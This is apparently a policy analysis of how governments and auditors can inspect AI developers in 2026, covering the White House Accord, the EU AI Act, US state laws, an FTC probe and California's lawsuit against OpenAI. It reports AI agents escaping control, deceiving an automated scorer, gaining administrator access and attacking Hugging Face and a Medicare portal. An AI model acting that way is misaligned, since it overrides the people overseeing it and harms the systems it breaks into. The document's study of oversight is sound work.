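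*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers in early August to clear up confusion about the rules. The administration finalised its testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, a coalition of groups asked for its release, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while drafting its own rules. There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. Those reasons are much weaker for basic terms, such as which models the framework covers and what happens if a model does badly.

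### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
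3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

These layers roughly correspond to the three lines model, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because this assessment concerns actual practice, a thorough auditor would want to know about every exemption from monitoring. OpenAI has not asked any of its four embedded assessors to identify them all.

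The accord gives the auditor no right to particular records, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

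The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors could still agree on how to test a monitor, but their lawyers may make them wary of agreeing on when to stop training.

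On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said after its first meeting that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group has 120 days to report, so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement.

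The first dates for the accord itself came from a meeting on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026
- announce by the same day a process for introducing the internal controls
- have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027
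- "aim to" have the independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

An auditor who starts on 31 December would have one month before that meeting, enough time for something like the limited assurance described earlier. The first committee meetings are therefore likely to discuss plans and early impressions more than audit results. The dates are still useful because anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

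### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives a government the broadest legal right to examine AI models. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical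 means, including access to the source code.

Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores such a request.

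These powers cover some of a developer's conduct. The act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can ask for evidence that they did. Article 91 would clearly allow it to request the results and dates of every test run before a release. However, neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff under oath, so the Commission has to know what to ask for and work from the answers the developer writes.

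It is also uncertain whether the act covers internal models. The duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and the act's introductory text excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. An unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the act did not cover that model at the time. The Commission could reply that the duties cover a model's development once the company releases it, but that argument would come months after the attack and would fail if OpenAI never released the model.

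### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not follow the code must still obey the act, but has to demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. The code lets a developer skip this outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but developers could come to rely on it, because those that offer unattractive terms will have more trouble finding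 evaluators.

The code's most useful rule for checking conduct requires signatories to reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year, and to record and explain any instances in which they did not follow them. They then send the assessment to the AI Office. This covers exceptions and missed checks, which policy documents usually omit. The developer still compiles the record, and it can include only the lapses that somebody noticed. But a false record would be risky, because the Commission could later use Article 91 to demand the evidence behind it.

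Signatories also have to file an initial report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

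The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face attack, but the agents had tried to deceive an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that meets the definition. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI disclosed at least four weeks after recording it, would be even harder to fit within it.

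The summaries of internal use matter more for oversight because they cover models the public has never seen. But they summarise risk assessments, and can omit events such as someone switching off a monitor. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect a company's systems. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, although starting in 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold for large companies.

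New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to assess large developers and publish annual reports. A permanent office could compare reports from different companies and notice, for example, that a developer with thousands of agents never reports an incident.

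Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. How much the audits reveal about a company's conduct will depend on what auditors have to check. They could find breaches the company had not noticed if they sample releases and monitoring records, but they will learn little beyond what is on its website if they only confirm that it has a safety framework.

California has also begun to regulate auditors. State laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, began with different approaches in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register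 would help a developer's board choose an auditor, but neither approach would force a developer to open its records to an auditor.

| Law | Who inspects or receives reports | What they may see | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, and experts it appoints | Documents, information and the model itself, including source code | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
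| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers' disclosures and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent auditors | Evidence for an annual audit; extent not confirmed | Audits from 2028 | Not confirmed |

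The American laws rely on developers' own reports or third-party audits. The EU's act is the only one in the table that clearly entitles officials to test a model themselves.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

Investigators can demand records that companies would not include in routine reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies in 2026. The law firm Baker Botts says that the investigation concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices and that the FTC will probably compel executives to testify and produce documents.

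If a company tells the public that it monitors every agent and its records show otherwise, that gap between policy and practice may itself be illegal under deception law. The FTC can order a company to hand over internal messages, answer written questions and provide witnesses, and can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

The FTC's weaknesses are secrecy and limited penalties. Its investigations are normally confidential until they end in a complaint or settlement, so the public may learn nothing for years. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, though it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order can require regular outside assessments for many years, as FTC orders in privacy cases often have. That could give an assessor a secure position that no voluntary agreement at OpenAI or Anthropic yet provides.

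The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is discussing the accord with companies he is investigating. He has said he will strictly enforce existing law, and nothing public suggests that his dual role has affected the investigation. But a company that receives an FTC demand may wonder whether cooperating with the White House will lead to more lenient treatment.

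### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law are both older and much broader than SB 53.

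The central allegation is that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's August report had already described one such case, in which agents took control of a server.

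The state says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", because it could include 80 brief contacts with forbidden websites or several attacks as serious as the one on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

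Apart from that admission, the complaint appears to reveal few internal records, and the state blames OpenAI for this. According to a passage The Vanguard USA takes from the news site CyberScoop, the state alleges that the company has given investigators little beyond public material, self-serving blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

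OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. He said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into systems they should not have entered. But it does not answer the allegation about the subpoena, which concerns OpenAI's behaviour after the attack. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

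California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be only $200,000, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require monitoring or independent inspections and punish OpenAI for disobeying.

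The case could also bring out records that the subpoena did not. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. In the recent *Musk v. Altman* trial, for example, Zico Kolter testified about two delayed models, and his testimony is still the best public evidence of how the SSC uses its power. However, a settlement before trial could leave most of the evidence private.

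### Speed, legal force and expertise

The responses to the Hugging Face attack allow a fairly direct comparison between invited and compelled review. OpenAI agreed to give METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, and they published their analysis six weeks after the attack. California could compel evidence, but four months after the attack it was still complaining that it had received little.

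But California was probably asking for more sensitive material. METR's agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings. A subpoena can cover every message staff exchanged before they let the test continue in June. OpenAI had much more reason to resist handing those over, because they might show negligence. Invited reviewers can work quickly partly because companies ask them to look at less threatening material.

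Technical knowledge is also unevenly distributed. AISI employs people who can test an unfamiliar model but has no right to demand access to one. An attorney general's office can demand a whole archive but may not have anyone who can tell which of a million agent transcripts matter. It can hire experts, but many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or have signed confidentiality agreements with them. The EU comes closest to combining technical expertise with legal power, since its AI Office has technical staff and a legal right of access, which it can appoint outside experts to use.

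Compulsion can make people more guarded. Engineers who expect prosecutors to read their messages may discuss a failed safeguard by phone, and lawyers may take over the investigation of incidents. A developer might also hesitate to invite an organisation like METR if a court could later demand the organisation's notes. This is a serious drawback because much of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents came from candid staff records.

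Compulsory inspection may tempt companies to write less down, but that isn't a good reason to rely on consent alone. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 because nobody had to provide it, and no outsider has publicly accounted for the 80 incidents that California alleges. A legal duty to keep certain records, such as monitoring logs and safety approvals, would reduce this temptation. Officials could leave routine testing to voluntary arrangements and use compulsion only when a company refuses access or evidence suggests it has concealed something.

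Democrats in Congress will also gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, having won both chambers in November (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They plan to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, although chip exports and a scandal at Nvidia will compete for their attention. A committee can call executives and demand documents long before a court would reach trial, but few congressional offices have the staff to check technical answers.

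### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would make outside audits a national requirement. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill's duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that train the most capable models would have to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

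The government would license these verifiers and could revoke their licences if their work proved unreliable. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could compete to develop better methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

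Licensing would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but competition could weaken that incentive. If developers choose among licensed verifiers, they may prefer the least demanding one, much as Countrywide moved to a more lenient bank regulator. The threat of losing a licence helps only if someone discovers that a verifier missed a problem, which may take a visible accident.

OpenAI supports the mandatory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer might like the July version because it would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single federal scheme.

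After the election, Trahan was reworking that provision so that the bill would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

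The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to become the committee's chairman in January. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, four short of the number normally needed to force a vote, and Trump, who prefers what he calls "self-policing", could veto any bill that passes. A federal audit requirement therefore still needs Republican support, which may be harder to get for a version that leaves stricter state laws in place.
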